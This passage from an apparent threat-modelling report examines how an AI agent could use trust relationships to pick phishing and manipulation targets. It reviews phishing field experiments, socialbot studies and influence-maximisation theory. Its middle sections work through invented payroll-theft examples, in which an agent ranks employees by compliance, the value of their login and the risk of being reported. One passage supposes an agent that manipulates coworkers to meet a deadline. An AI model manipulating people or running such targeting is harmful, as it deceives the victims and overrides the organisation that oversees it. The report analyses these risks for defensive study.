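More recent studies mostly test whether language models can tell how two people know each other. *Are they lovers or friends?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models dialogues from film scripts. The best models named a relationship that human readers had judged highly likely for about 75% to 80% of the English dialogues and 58% to 69% of the Korean ones. Some errors were bizarre, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash took a shop assistant and a customer for mother and child. Film dialogue is probably an easy case, because screenwriters have to make relationships clear to an audience.

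Real conversations are harder. *Who Are They to Each Other?* (Guan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell from transcripts of 607 conversations if the two people already knew each other. GPT-5 mini was right 67.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 65.7%, but always answering that they knew each other would have been right 72.7% of the time. GPT-5 mini did beat that constant answer on macro F1, a measure that gives both answers equal weight, scoring 60.4% against about 42%. Setting GPT-5.4 to reason longer made it less accurate. An agent in a company would mostly deal with relationships between coworkers, and GPT-5 mini identified two of the 15 coworker conversations. People found the task hard too, and individual readers were right 70.6% of the time on a sample of 50 transcripts.

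*FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell strangers from people who know each other when the topic of conversation gives no clues. It used 20-second clips of 96 pairs, half of them strangers, all playing the same icebreaker game. From a transcript alone, none of the models tested did reliably better than chance. From audio, the best model was right 66.7% of the time. Much of the evidence of familiarity seems to lie in timing and tone of voice, which an agent can't get from email.

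None of these tests closely resembles an agent's situation. An agent could have years of messages between the same two people, along with their calendars and records of their decisions, and it could use a newer model than those tested. It would probably recognise friends and coworkers much better than these figures suggest.

When an agent chooses a target, power matters more than familiarity. *PIVOTS-Bench* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) had models watch short videos and rate how each person saw their relationship with the other, so the ratings for the two people could differ. When rating how equal or unequal the two were in power on a five-point scale, GPT-5 agreed with the reference rating 65% of the time on one set of videos and 74% on another, compared with 20% for random guessing. However, GPT-5 had also drafted the reference ratings, and human annotators changed only about a quarter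 of them. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, reached 72% on the second set, which suggests that one answer may have been common enough to make the task easy.

Research on whether language models can judge trust itself seems scarce. Debnath and colleagues ran a pilot in which four models followed five invented conversations between a professor and a prospective PhD student. GPT-4o's assessments sounded sensible, describing trust as growing while the student did well and as strained after he missed a deadline. But it also credited the professor with advice he hadn't given. One question was unclear about who was trusting whom, and some models assessed trust in one direction while others assessed it in both. Because the conversations were invented, the pilot had no correct answers to compare the models' assessments against.

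### From an estimate to a particular request

An agent with a request to make needs to know whether Ines would approve this change because Halvard's name is on it. In the invented figures for last quarter, she granted 30 of his 31 requests. If she also granted 29 of 30 requests from everyone else, his name adds almost nothing, because she approves nearly everything. If she granted only 15 of the other 30, his name may matter a lot, but she may also approve his requests more often because he writes better code.

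Past approvals can't tell these explanations apart, because Halvard's name always came with Halvard's work. To test them, somebody would have to send similar requests under different names, as researchers have done with phishing messages that impersonated the recipients' friends. Without such a test, an agent could still use its estimate to choose whom to approach, but it would be guessing at the effect of the name.

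Her record also covers only what Halvard has asked for. If all 31 requests were routine fixes, it doesn't show how she would respond if he asked her to change the account that salaries are paid from. She might approve that as quickly as the rest, or she might phone to check first.

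## How much a trusted name raises compliance

*Social Phishing* (Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) probably still provides the clearest evidence that a friend's name makes people more likely to comply. In the experiment, students at Indiana University received the same request under different names.

### The Indiana experiment

In April 2005, the researchers collected public friendship listings from social network sites and kept those involving Indiana students. They then emailed students aged 18 to 24 a link to a website that asked for their university username and password, though its address plainly did not belong to the university. The email appeared to come from a friend's address for one group and from an invented person with a university address for the control group. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the student entered a valid username and password, which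 they checked without storing the passwords.

| Apparent sender | Students targeted | Entered valid credentials | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend | 487 | 349 (72%) | 68% to 76% |
| An unknown person at the university | 94 | 15 (16%) | 9% to 23% |

The friend's name raised the success rate by 56 percentage points, to 4.5 times the rate without it, much more than the researchers had expected. 70% of the successful logins came in the first 12 hours. Students who logged in saw a false notice that the server was overloaded and that they should try again later. Some came back and gave their password more than 80 times.

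The effect was largest among science students. None of the 17 in the control group fell for the email, but 77 of the 96 who got it from a "friend" did. Technology students were the most resistant, but 36% of them still gave their password to a site that a friend seemed to recommend.

Women were more likely than men to fall for a friend's email. The researchers also compared the apparent sender's gender with the recipient's:

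| Apparent sender | Male recipients | Female recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Male friend | 53% | 78% |
| Female friend | 68% | 76% |

Jagatic and colleagues concluded that the attack worked better when the friend was of the opposite gender, but their results clearly support this only for men. Men were 15 percentage points more likely to comply when the friend was a woman. For women the gap was two points, which could easily be chance.

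A third condition would have been the most useful for judging relationship graphs, but a coding error spoiled it. The researchers meant to send students a message that appeared to have been passed around a group of their friends and forwarded by a well-connected student. They expected this to work even better than a single friend's name. Recipients instead got a message that they had supposedly written themselves, and some took it for a virus. Still, 139 of the 260 students (53%) entered their credentials, more than three times the control group's rate.

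The three groups total 841 students, but the paper reports that 921 received attacks and doesn't explain the difference. *Social Phishing* appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2007 with the same totals.

### What the 72% depends on

The control group was small, with 15 successes among 94 students, so the true ratio between the two groups could plausibly lie anywhere from about 2.8 to 7.2. Even a ratio of 2.8 would be a large effect. The control group's 16% success rate isn't unusual. Sommestad and Karlzén, in *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility*, covered 48 papers and found an average rate of 21%, although that average combines very different messages.

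A bigger concern is that the researchers chose students according to how much they had disclosed about themselves online, so that the sample would resemble typical phishing victims rather than typical students. Someone who lists dozens of friends on a public site may be used to getting links from them. A friend's name might have less effect on a person like Ruth, who discloses little and checks everything.

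Email has also changed since 2005. Forging a friend's address was easy then, but few people knew it. Many participants in the Indiana study were convinced that the researchers had broken into their email accounts, because they could think of no other explanation. Mail systems now catch many forged addresses, so an attacker would more often have to hijack the friend's real account. A message from that account would be more convincing than the forged emails in the Indiana study, but harder to send.

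Changing the sender from a stranger to a friend also changes several things at once. A student expects to hear from friends and has no reason to expect a link from a stranger across campus, so some of the 56 points may come from the email seeming normal and not from trust in the friend. The distinction hardly matters to an attacker, but it does to an agent trying to estimate trust. Ines, for example, may open Halvard's requests quickly only because he sends her several a week.

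Most importantly for target selection, the researchers did not measure how close the friends were. They counted anyone linked to the student on a social network site as a "friend", which could mean a roommate or somebody the student had met once at a party. The experiment shows that a known name works far better than an unknown one, but not whether a close friend's name works better than a distant friend's. It therefore doesn't support the idea that an agent gains by ranking a target's friends by tie strength.

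### A sender the target has barely met

The closest later test is *Which Phish Get Caught?* (2011), which also compared known and unknown senders. It surveyed psychology and information systems students at a large American university. Two weeks later, when the students thought the study was over, each got a short email with a link. The sender, chosen at random, was either someone they had dealt with when signing up or a researcher from another university whom they had never met. The analysis covered 595 students.

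When the email came from a known sender, 136 of 272 recipients (50%) clicked the link, compared with 110 of 323 (34%) when the sender was unknown. The known name raised the click rate by 16 percentage points. The increase was larger when the link showed an ordinary web address (56% against 34%) than when it showed only a string of numbers (43% against 34%). A known name seems to raise clicks less when something else about the message looks wrong.

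This effect is much smaller than the one in the Indiana experiment. Closeness may matter after all, since the known sender here was barely an acquaintance, but the two experiments also asked people to do different things. Clicking a link is a smaller risk than entering a password, which Indiana asked for. A third of these students clicked for a complete stranger, which left less room for a familiar name to make a difference. Settling the question would require sending the same people the same request from both close and distant friends.

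Few researchers have run similar experiments, and the reaction at Indiana may be one reason. The university's support centre received only 30 complaints, but some students called the experiment illegal and wanted the researchers fired or prosecuted. Others had wasted time changing their passwords after friends told them about emails sent in their names.

### Obeying a colonel who doesn't exist

A sender's rank can also raise compliance. Aaron Ferguson tested this at the US Military Academy at West Point in spring 2004, as he describes in EDUCAUSE's *Fostering E-Mail Security Awareness*. He sent 512 randomly chosen cadets an email from a fictitious colonel about a problem with their grade report, with a link to check it. Cadets could have looked the colonel up in the academy's address book, and his supposed office was on the seventh floor of a building that has no seventh floor. About 80%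 of the cadets clicked the link, including 90% of the freshmen, who had all had four hours of computer security lessons.

One cadet had doubts about the email but set them aside because the sender was a colonel. The cadets were responding to his rank. None of them could have had a relationship with this colonel, so a graph of who trusts whom would not have linked him to any of them.

We can't tell how much of the 80% was due to the rank, because Ferguson had no control group that got the same email from, say, a clerk. The email also arrived three weeks before the end of the semester, when cadets were anxious about grades. Three days before it went out, the academy's commandant had sent seniors a genuine request to check their grade reports. Ferguson argues that the request made little difference, since sophomores and juniors, who hadn't received it, clicked about as often as seniors did.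 That comparison is good evidence about the request, but it can't show whether anxiety about grades raised the click rate, because all the classes shared that anxiety.

The academy repeated the exercise with over 4,000 cadets in September 2004 and again in November 2005, using several kinds of message. Dodge and Ferguson, in *Using Phishing for User Email Security Awareness*, report much lower failure rates and suggest that the first result was high because the sample was small. Sample size can't be the whole explanation, because a random sample of 512 gives a margin of error of only about 3.5 points. The timing of the first email is a more likely cause. Most of the cadets who failed told the researchers they had found the emails odd but responded anyway.

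There is less evidence on authority from ordinary workplaces. *Spotlight on Phishing* (2021) found that an authoritative tone and appeals to curiosity tricked people more often than other approaches, but any sender can adopt an authoritative tone. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, worked with a company that planned to send staff a simulated email from a fraudster posing as the chief executive. The company cancelled that email after it caused confusion, so the study has no results for it.

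### Strangers whom people think they know

Benenson, Gassmann and Landwirth (2017), in *Unpacking Spear Phishing Susceptibility*, tested invented senders who had very common German names, no relationship with the target and no rank. In January 2014, they sent 1,255 people, nearly all of them students in Germany, a link to supposed photos from a New Year's Eve party. The link drew clicks from 194 of 975 people contacted by email (20%) and 119 of 280 contacted on Facebook (42.5%).

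The group's earlier study, from summer 2013, found the reverse, with 56% clicking by email and 38% on Facebook. The messages were similar, but only the earlier ones greeted recipients by first name. Benenson and colleagues think this may explain the drop from 56% to 20% by email, because people had long heard that fraudulent emails don't address them by name. They present this as a hypothesis, since the two studies also differed in participants and time of year. Hillman, Harel and Toch (2023) provide some support for it. In their study of about 5,000 employees at a financial institution in Israel, employees were more likely to engage with simulated phishing that used personalised phrasing. Language models can now write such phrasing for every recipient.

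These swings show that Indiana's 4.5-fold increase is not a general measure of how much a friend's name raises compliance, because the gain depends on how suspicious the same message would look without the name. If 56% of people already click on a stranger's link, a friend's name can multiply the rate by 1.8 at most.

Benenson and colleagues also asked people why they had or hadn't clicked. Of the 117 who gave reasons for clicking, 19 (16%) thought they knew or might know the sender. One had a friend with the same first name. An attacker who uses a common name can therefore sometimes benefit from a relationship by accident.

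Of the 502 people who explained why they hadn't clicked, half (254) mentioned that they didn't know the sender, and only three pointed out that a dangerous message can also come from someone they do know. People's accounts of their own decisions aren't fully reliable, but these suggest that many people judge a message mainly by whether they know the sender. A message from a friend's hijacked account passes that test. Benenson and colleagues are reluctant to tell people to stop using it. It is usually right, and an employee who doubted every message from a colleague would get much less work done.

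The invented sender's gender made no significant difference in this study, by email or on Facebook. A full Facebook profile with photos and friends didn't make recipients significantly more likely to click, either. Slightly more people clicked when the profile was nearly empty.

### Mutual friends

An attacker who can't use a friend's name may be able to become a contact instead. Benenson and colleagues cite an automated attack in which researchers used 102 fake accounts, called socialbots, to befriend more than 3,000 Facebook users. The socialbots first sent friend requests to 5,053 users chosen at random, and 19.3% accepted. They then sent 3,517 requests to friends of the people who had accepted, and 54.6% of this second group accepted. The acceptance rate rose with the number of mutual friends, to as much as 80%.

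A mutual friend works as a kind of endorsement, even though that friend never vouched for the socialbot and may have accepted its request without thinking. If Tomas accepts a stranger's friend request, the stranger looks safer to his friend Ines.

The jump from 19.3% to 54.6% probably overstates this effect, because the two groups contained different kinds of people. Among the randomly chosen users, those with more friends were more likely to accept a stranger. People with many friends are also more likely to appear on somebody else's friends list and to share many friends with a socialbot, so some of them would have accepted without any mutual friends. The researchers couldn't separate the two explanations because they didn't vary the number of mutual friends at random.

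Accepting a request also takes little effort and is far less risky than handing over a password. In an earlier Facebook experiment, researchers copied the profiles of five consenting users and sent friend requests from the copies to those users' existing friends. Each copy got more than 60% of its requests accepted, while profiles of invented strangers mostly got less than 30%. But when the accounts later sent their new contacts a link, about half of the recipients clicked it, whether the sender was a copied friend or an invented stranger.

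The friend's name may still have raised the click rate, even though links from strangers and from copied friends were clicked at the same rate. The strangers' links went only to people who had been willing to accept a stranger, while the copied friends' links went to people who hadn't. The second group was presumably more cautious, and might have clicked less without a friend's name.

### Are some people easier to deceive?

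An agent could look for people who are generally trusting or careless instead of looking for the right name to use. This would be simpler because it requires only a fact about each person and no graph, but it would work only if such traits were strong and held from one message to the next.

*Which Phish Get Caught?* measured eight aspects of students' general trust and distrust, such as whether they thought most people were honest. None of them predicted clicking across the whole sample. The researchers then looked separately at known senders, unknown senders and the two types of link. Four of the resulting 32 tests were statistically significant, where chance alone would produce one or two. In one, students who believed more in other people's integrity were more likely to click on a link from the known sender, as one would expect. But another suggests that students who expected deceit were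 also more likely to click on it.

The findings on other traits are less consistent. *Which phish get caught* (Moody, Galletta and Dunn, 2017), the journal version of the same research, lists curiosity and anxiety about the internet among the traits that make people more susceptible. In the 2011 analysis, curiosity had no significant effect, and anxious students were, if anything, less likely to click. In both versions, a known sender raises the risk.

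Gender is a similarly unreliable predictor. Women were more susceptible in the Indiana study, but *Which Phish Get Caught?* and Benenson and colleagues found no significant difference. Neither did Lain and colleagues after accounting for participants' jobs.

Lain and colleagues' study is the best of these for judging how much individuals differ, because it followed the same people for 15 months. In that time, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. These were broad attacks that didn't use colleagues' names. Employees clicked on only 5.7% of the emails, but 32% of employees clicked at least once, 1,448 (about 10%) clicked at least twice, and one person fell for six.

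Chance and missing warnings, rather than unusual gullibility, can explain most of the 1,448 employees who clicked more than once. Each employee got eight emails, so some would click twice by chance. The company had also put warnings on the emails for two thirds of the employees, who clicked far less than the rest. If everyone with the same type of warning had been equally likely to click on each email, about 1,200 people would still have clicked more than once. The actual number was about a fifth higher, so employees did differ in how likely they were to click.

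Luck also affects how to interpret *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), which followed more than 1,300 employees through a year of simulated phishing with immediate feedback. About 70% of those who fell for one email did not fall for another. The paper presents this as a benefit of the training. In Lain and colleagues' data, 69% of the people who clicked once never clicked again, even though the company had given half of its employees no such training.

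Lain and colleagues found that employees aged 18 and 19 clicked the most. People who used computers mainly for one specialised program, such as shop staff, clicked more than both office workers and people who rarely used a computer. An agent could learn someone's job from a staff page, but it would gain little from this. Judging from the study's test statistics, age and type of computer use each explain less than 0.2% of the variation in how many emails people clicked on. Much of that variation is luck, which no trait could predict, but age and computer use are still very weak clues for picking out one employee.

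Who is vulnerable may also depend on what the message asks for. In West Point's exercise of November 2005, Dodge and Ferguson found that younger classes were more likely to click on a link or open an attachment, while older classes were more likely to give out sensitive personal information when asked. An agent that had learned who tends to comply with one kind of request could therefore pick the wrong people for another.

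## Choosing whom to approach

An agent that has estimated who trusts whom still has to decide whom to ask. The person most likely to comply may be unable to help much, and someone who could help more may report the request. The illustrative formula below combines these considerations, but it doesn't describe how any real agent decides.

gain = (chance of compliance, given trust) × (value of what the target can grant) − (chance of being reported) × (cost of exposure) − effort

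Suppose a criminal's agent wants a login to the payroll system and plans to ask for it in Halvard's name. Ines's login opens only a test copy with made-up salaries. Tomas's opens the real salary records, and Ruth's also lets the user change which bank accounts the salaries go to. In the invented numbers below, the criminal loses 40 if exposed and each approach takes 2 in effort, in the same units as the value of a login.

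| Target | Chance of compliance | Value of login | Chance of a report | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 45% | 20 | 10% | 9 − 4 − 2 = 3 |
| Tomas | 25% | 60 | 15% | 15 − 6 − 2 = 7 |
| Ruth | 5% | 100 | 60% | 5 − 24 − 2 = −21 |

Ines is the most trusting of the three, but Tomas is the best choice because his login is worth three times as much as hers. Ruth's login is the most valuable, but the agent should still leave her alone. Ranking people by trust alone works better when they can all grant the same thing, as when the agent needed one approval for its payroll change. Ines was the best choice in that case.

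The company can change some of these numbers. If Tomas became twice as likely to report a suspicious request, the gain from asking him would drop to 1 and the agent would do better to ask Ines. Training one employee may therefore just move the attack to another. If the criminal lost 90 from exposure instead of 40, all three gains would be negative and the agent would have no reason to ask anyone.

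*Anti reconnaissance tools detecting targeted socialbots* (2014) examined a related defence, in which an organisation monitors the profiles of carefully chosen members for approaches by fake accounts. Attackers who knew about the monitoring would most likely send friend requests at random, which gained them few connections. The risk of exposure can therefore make choosing targets carefully less attractive than choosing them at random.

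Exposure may not matter at all to an agent that manipulates people in the course of ordinary work. An agent with a Friday deadline might treat a complaint to its manager as no worse than a refusal. Without the loss from exposure, the gains in the table become 7 for Ines, 13 for Tomas and 3 for Ruth, so the agent has a reason to try all three.

Using the formula also requires knowing the numbers, but the agent can only estimate them. The highest of many uncertain estimates tends to be an overestimate. Suppose 300 employees each have a 20% chance of complying, and the agent's estimates vary around that figure with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. Its highest estimate will probably be close to 50%, but the person it picks will still have only a 20% chance of complying. Choosing by trust helps only if people differ by more than the agent's typical error.

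### Asking more than one person

The agent could ask both Tomas and Ines. Their separate gains add up to 10, but asking both is worth only 8.35. Ines's login matters only if Tomas refuses, which he does 75% of the time, so the expected value of the logins is 15 + 0.75 × 9 = 21.75. If the two decide independently, the chance that at least one reports the request is 1 − 0.85 × 0.90, or 23.5%, which lowers the plan's value by 9.4. Effort lowers it by another 4. Asking Ines as well as Tomas therefore adds 1.35, less than half of what asking her alone would be worth.

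Marketers face a similar problem when they choose who gets free samples. Two people with the same friends are a poor pair to choose, even if both are popular. In *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003) studied influence maximisation, the problem of choosing a fixed number of people, *k*, so that as many others as possible eventually adopt a product or an idea.

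In one of their models, everyone who adopts gets a single chance to win over each neighbour in the network, with a set probability for each pair. Those who adopt then get their own chance with their neighbours, and so on until nobody new joins. Kempe and colleagues proved that the expected number of adopters is submodular, which means that it has diminishing returns: a person adds at least as much to a small group as to any larger group that contains it. In symbols, for groups *S* and *T* with *S* inside *T*, and any person *v*,

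*f*(*S* ∪ {*v*}) − *f*(*S*) ≥ *f*(*T* ∪ {*v*}) − *f*(*T*)

Their proof starts by fixing the outcome of every chance event in advance, so that each link either passes on influence or doesn't. Each chosen person then reaches a fixed set of people. Someone added to the group contributes only the people whom nobody else in the group reaches, and fewer such people remain as the group grows. This is true however the chance events turn out, so it is also true on average.

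Finding the best group is NP-hard, which in practice means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A greedy method is much simpler. It picks the person who adds the most, then the person who adds the most to that choice, and continues until it has *k* people. It can miss the best group, as in this invented example, where an agent wants six colleagues, A to F, to back a proposal and can win over two people whom they follow:

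| Person | Colleagues who would follow |
|---|---|
| Halvard | B, C, D, E |
| Ines | A, B, C |
| Tomas | D, E, F |

The greedy method picks Halvard first because he brings four colleagues. Adding either Ines or Tomas then brings one more, for a total of five. Choosing Ines and Tomas instead would have brought all six.

Kempe and colleagues used an older theorem by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher. Under this theorem, the greedy group achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible result if returns diminish and adding a person never reduces the total.

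To see why, suppose the greedy method has picked some people and still falls short of the best group's result. Adding all *k* members of the best group would close the gap. Because returns diminish, at least one of them would close at least 1/*k* of it if added alone. The greedy method picks someone at least that good, so each step leaves at most 1 − 1/*k* of the gap. After *k* steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/*k*)*ᵏ* of the best group's result, which is always less than 1/*e*, or about 37%. With two picks, the greedy method is guaranteed to achieve at least 75% of the best result, and in the example it achieved 83%.

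The theorem requires that adding a person never makes a plan worse, so it doesn't cover the gain formula, under which adding Ruth to that plan would make it worse. Influence maximisation can give people different values, but it includes no penalty for being reported. It suits a campaign to build apparent support better than an attempt to get one password.

Kempe and colleagues also ran simulations on a network of 10,748 physicists, linked by the papers they had written together. In one model, the greedy method reached about 18% more people than choosing the physicists with the most links, and over 40% more than choosing those with the shortest average distance to everyone else. The best-connected physicists often belonged to the same cluster, so choosing several of them added little. In another model, where each joint paper gave a physicist a 10% chance of influencing a co-author, even choosing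 at random reached more people than choosing the best-connected physicists once more than 12 were chosen.

These simulations used assumed strengths of influence and involved no actual persuasion. An agent would first have to estimate those strengths, and errors in its estimates could easily cancel an 18% advantage.

### Choosing again after each reply

An agent could also choose people one at a time, asking Tomas and waiting for his answer before deciding whether to ask Ines. Suppose Tomas complies 25% of the time, reports the request 15% of the time and otherwise ignores it. If he complies, asking Ines would add nothing. If he reports it, the company warns everybody and the agent gives up. The agent asks Ines only in the remaining 60% of cases. This plan is worth 7 + 0.60 × 3 = 8.8, slightly more than the 8.35 from asking both at once.

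Waiting is more useful when replies also reveal new parts of the graph. *Quantifying Privacy Vulnerability to Socialbot Attacks* (Li, Smith and colleagues, 2018) models a socialbot that collects private information by befriending people. Each new friend lets the bot see more connections, which it uses to choose the next person. It follows what Li and colleagues call an adaptive reconnaissance strategy, recalculating after every reply how to weigh each person's likelihood of accepting against what they would reveal and how much they would help with later requests.

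Golovin and Krause had shown in *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) that the greedy guarantee can still hold after this change if the expected contribution of any person never rises as replies come in. Li and colleagues wanted to collect a given amount of information, *Q*, with as few requests as possible, so their guarantee limits the number of requests. Under the same condition, the greedy method needs at most 1 + ln *Q* times as many requests as the best strategy. For *Q* = 100, that is about 5.6 times, which is a weak guarantee, although the method usually does better than its worst case.

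Sending requests one at a time is slow. *Adaptive Reconnaissance Attacks with Near-Optimal Parallel Batching* (Li, Smith and Thai, 2017) lets the attacker send several requests at once and, once the network has changed, retry people who refused. Batching saves time, but the attacker chooses whom to ask with less information than it would have had if it had waited for each reply.

### When one acceptance leads to another

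The condition fails if people are more willing to accept someone whom their friends have already accepted. If Ines's acceptance makes Ruth more likely to accept, it raises Ruth's expected contribution. A greedy method may miss this gain by passing over Ines for someone who offers slightly more right away.

Li and colleagues measured the problem with a number, δ, the largest factor by which anyone's chance of accepting can grow during the attack. A member of the best group might contribute δ times as much later as now, so the greedy method can count on closing only 1/(*k*δ) of the gap at each step. After *k* steps, the share it can count on is roughly 1 − *e*^(−1/δ):

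| Largest growth in a person's chance of accepting (δ) | Guaranteed share of the best result |
|---|---|
| 1 (no growth) | 63% |
| 2 | 39% |
| 4 | 22% |
| 10 | 10% |

In the socialbot experiment that Benenson and colleagues cite, acceptance was up to four times as high among people with many mutual friends as among randomly chosen users. If the same person's chance of accepting could grow that much, δ would be about 4 and the guarantee would fall to around a fifth of the best result.

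Some people may refuse a request until they share a certain number of mutual friends with the sender, and *Adaptive crawling with cautious users* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2019) models this behaviour. Suppose an attacker can make four requests. Ruth is worth 100 to the attacker but accepts only after three particular colleagues have. Those colleagues are worth 1 each, four other people are worth 2 each, and all seven always accept. The greedy method chooses the four people worth 2, for a total of 8. Choosing the three colleagues and then Ruth gives 103. Raising Ruth's value can make the greedy result an arbitrarily small share of the best one, so no general guarantee is possible for the greedy method. The paper proves a guarantee only under certain conditions.

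Kempe and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. In their second model, a person adopts once the combined weight of neighbours who have adopted passes a threshold. If the thresholds are fixed in advance, no fast method can guarantee any meaningful share of the best result, unless a very widely held assumption in computer science is wrong. They recovered the 63% guarantee by drawing each threshold at random, to reflect that an outsider doesn't know it. Averaged over the possible thresholds, each additional neighbour who adopts raises the person's chance of adopting gradually.

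A method that looks only one step ahead loses its guarantee, but Ruth is still at risk because an attacker who has already chosen her can work backwards from her. *An Approximation Algorithm for Active Friending in Online Social Networks* (2018) studies how to find a small set of people to befriend so that one particular person becomes likely enough to accept a friend request.

Reaching one particular person seems to be hard. In simulations on a Twitter network, Li and colleagues (2018) found that a single individual's resistance score was about 11 times as high as the whole network's, under each of three assumptions about how people respond to requests. The choice of assumption mattered even more, since the network's resistance was about 73 times as high when people judged a request by the proportion of friends they shared with the sender as when everyone had a fixed chance of accepting.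 An attacker who doesn't know how people decide therefore can't tell whether a plan will work.

### Reaching chosen employees through their colleagues

In the thesis's second study, Elyashar tested the indirect approach on real people, using socialbots on Facebook and on Xing, a professional network. For each company, Elyashar picked ten employees at random as targets. A socialbot sent friend requests first to the targets' friends at the same company and then to the targets themselves.

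| Network and company | Colleagues who accepted | Targets who accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, first | 41 of 114 (36%) | 5 of 10 |
| Facebook, second | 31 of 104 (30%) | 7 of 10 |
| Facebook, third | 83 of 209 (40%) | 4 of 10 |
| Xing, first | 8 of 61 (13%) | 2 of 10 |
| Xing, second | 117 of 231 (51%) | 6 of 10 |

The socialbots reached 40% to 70% of targets on Facebook and 20% to 60% on Xing. These percentages are very uncertain because there were only ten targets per company. If five out of ten targets accept, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 76%.

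Elyashar had no comparison group of targets who got a request without preparation, so the study can't establish how much the mutual friends helped. The colleagues are a rough substitute, since the socialbots approached them earlier and usually with fewer mutual friends. Across all five companies, 48% of targets accepted, compared with 39% of colleagues. Chance could explain this difference. But the comparison may understate the benefit of preparation, because the colleagues probably had more friends than the targets and so were readier to accept a stranger.

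Having more mutual friends may also help. Of the ten targets who shared at least 17 friends with the socialbot, seven accepted, compared with 17 of the other 40, but again the numbers are small. At the second Facebook company, where the socialbot reached the most targets, none of them shared more than 11 friends with it. On Xing, one target accepted with a single mutual friend.

The indirect approach also took about 32 requests for each target reached. The socialbots sent 769 requests to employees, including the targets, and reached 24 targets. Any of those employees could have reported the account. The success rates leave out four other socialbots that Facebook or Xing stopped before they could finish. According to the thesis, a low acceptance rate can itself trigger a network's defences, so an attacker who chooses badly early on may never reach the target.

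Like the thesis's first study, this one is more than a decade old, but it shows that an attacker can sometimes reach a chosen employee by approaching that person's friends, without knowing anything about who trusts whom.

### What criminals did with hijacked accounts

Criminals who take over an employee's email account gain a list of people who know the employee. In *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019) studied how criminals used these lists. They searched 113 million emails sent by employees of 92 organisations between April and October 2018, and added attacks that users and administrators had reported. They found 154 hijacked accounts that had together sent phishing emails to more than 100,000 people.

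Ho and colleagues couldn't see how the attackers had chosen recipients, so they inferred it from who received the emails.

| Apparent choice of recipients | Hijacked accounts |
|---|---|
| Many people with little connection to the account | 63 (41%) |
| The owner's recent contacts | 44 (29%) |
| Fellow employees across the organisation | 39 (25%) |
| Other organisations in the same industry | 2 (1%) |
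| Unclear | 6 (4%) |

The largest group of attackers ignored the account owner's relationships. Even the 44 attackers who used recent contacts probably made little attempt to choose among them. Ho and colleagues put an account in this group if it sent phishing emails to at least a third of the addresses its owner had written to in the previous 30 days. An attacker who read the mailbox and picked the one contact most likely to comply would not have been in this group.

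The attackers tailored their messages just as rarely. They relied on details of the recipient or the organisation in only 13 of 180 incidents (7%), and addressed recipients by name in only three. In most incidents, they sent a vague notice about a shared document or a problem with the recipient's account.

The study may have missed the most careful attackers. The researchers' detector looked partly for emails with many recipients, so it was poorly suited to catching a message sent to one colleague. Users reported most of the known phishing emails, but a well-chosen target who never becomes suspicious has no reason to report the email. The study is therefore only weak evidence that selective attacks were rare in 2018, though it is good evidence that crude ones were common.

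Crude attacks also worked often enough to be worthwhile. Attackers used at least 17 of the 154 accounts (11%) to hijack another account at the same organisation. The successful attackers typically contacted 542 of the account owner's coworkers for each new account they hijacked, and the most efficient contacted 26. Ho and colleagues didn't report whether attackers who used recent contacts did better than the rest, which would have been the most useful comparison for judging target selection.

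### Was effort the obstacle?

Ho and colleagues suggest that the emails may have been generic because the attackers' simple methods worked well enough and more careful work wouldn't have been worth the effort. They also suggest that ordinary phishers may have moved to hijacked accounts because attacks from outside had become too difficult, and kept their old habits. They conclude that they can't determine the reason from their data.

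Of the 107 attackers who received a reply from a recipient, 27 wrote back to reassure someone who had asked whether the email was genuine. They made this manual effort after the recipient had shown some interest. Attackers can therefore choose targets without a graph, by sending a crude message to everyone and then concentrating on those who answer.

AutoProfiler's low costs suggest that language models make reading a mailbox much cheaper. If effort was the only thing keeping criminals from choosing their targets carefully, we should expect them to become much more selective.

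But an invented example based on Ho and colleagues' success rates suggests that effort may not have been the main obstacle. Suppose each new account is worth $1,000 to a criminal, and each recipient has a 0.5% chance of reporting the email. The criminal can write to 542 employees at the typical success rate, or choose ten contacts well enough to match the best success rate in the study.

| | Everyone | Ten chosen contacts |
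|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 542 | 10 |
| Success rate | 1 in 542 | 1 in 26 |
| Expected value of new accounts | $1,000 | $385 |
| Chance that somebody reports it | 93% | 5% |

Even when choosing the ten contacts is free, writing to everyone is better unless exposure costs the criminal more than about $700. If reading the mailbox took $200 worth of the criminal's time, that threshold would be about $920. Cheaper reading would therefore make careful choice worthwhile for some attackers, but many would still prefer to write to everyone. Both success rates come from attackers who succeeded, so the example makes both options look better than they are.

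Models also improve the crude approach of messaging everyone. A criminal who can have a model write a separate message to each of 542 employees has less need to choose ten of them. Cheap models could therefore lead criminals to tailor more messages without being much more selective about whom they target.

Choosing carefully whom to approach should matter most when an attacker can make only a few requests, when being reported once would ruin a valuable operation, or when only a few people can grant what the attacker wants. This applies to a spy who has spent months inside a defence company, but usually not to a criminal collecting passwords in bulk.

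## What language models add: phishing and persuasion experiments

Language models have made it easy to write a different message to every recipient. Researchers have measured how well this works in two kinds of experiment. Phishing experiments count how many people click on a link, while persuasion experiments test whether talking to a model changes what people think or do. In both, the researchers chose the participants, so the results are mostly about tailoring messages rather than selecting targets.

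### An automated phisher and human experts

In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a tool that looks a person up on the web, writes a profile of them, and writes and sends an email based on the profile. They recruited 101 people, mostly through university campuses and mailing lists, and randomly assigned them to four groups. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

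| Email | Clicked the link | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Control (adapted spam) | 3 of 26 (12%) | 4% to 29% |
| Written by human experts | 13 of 24 (54%) | 35% to 72% |
| Written by the tool alone | 14 of 26 (54%) | 35% to 71% |
| Written by the tool with human help | 14 of 25 (56%) | 37% to 73% |

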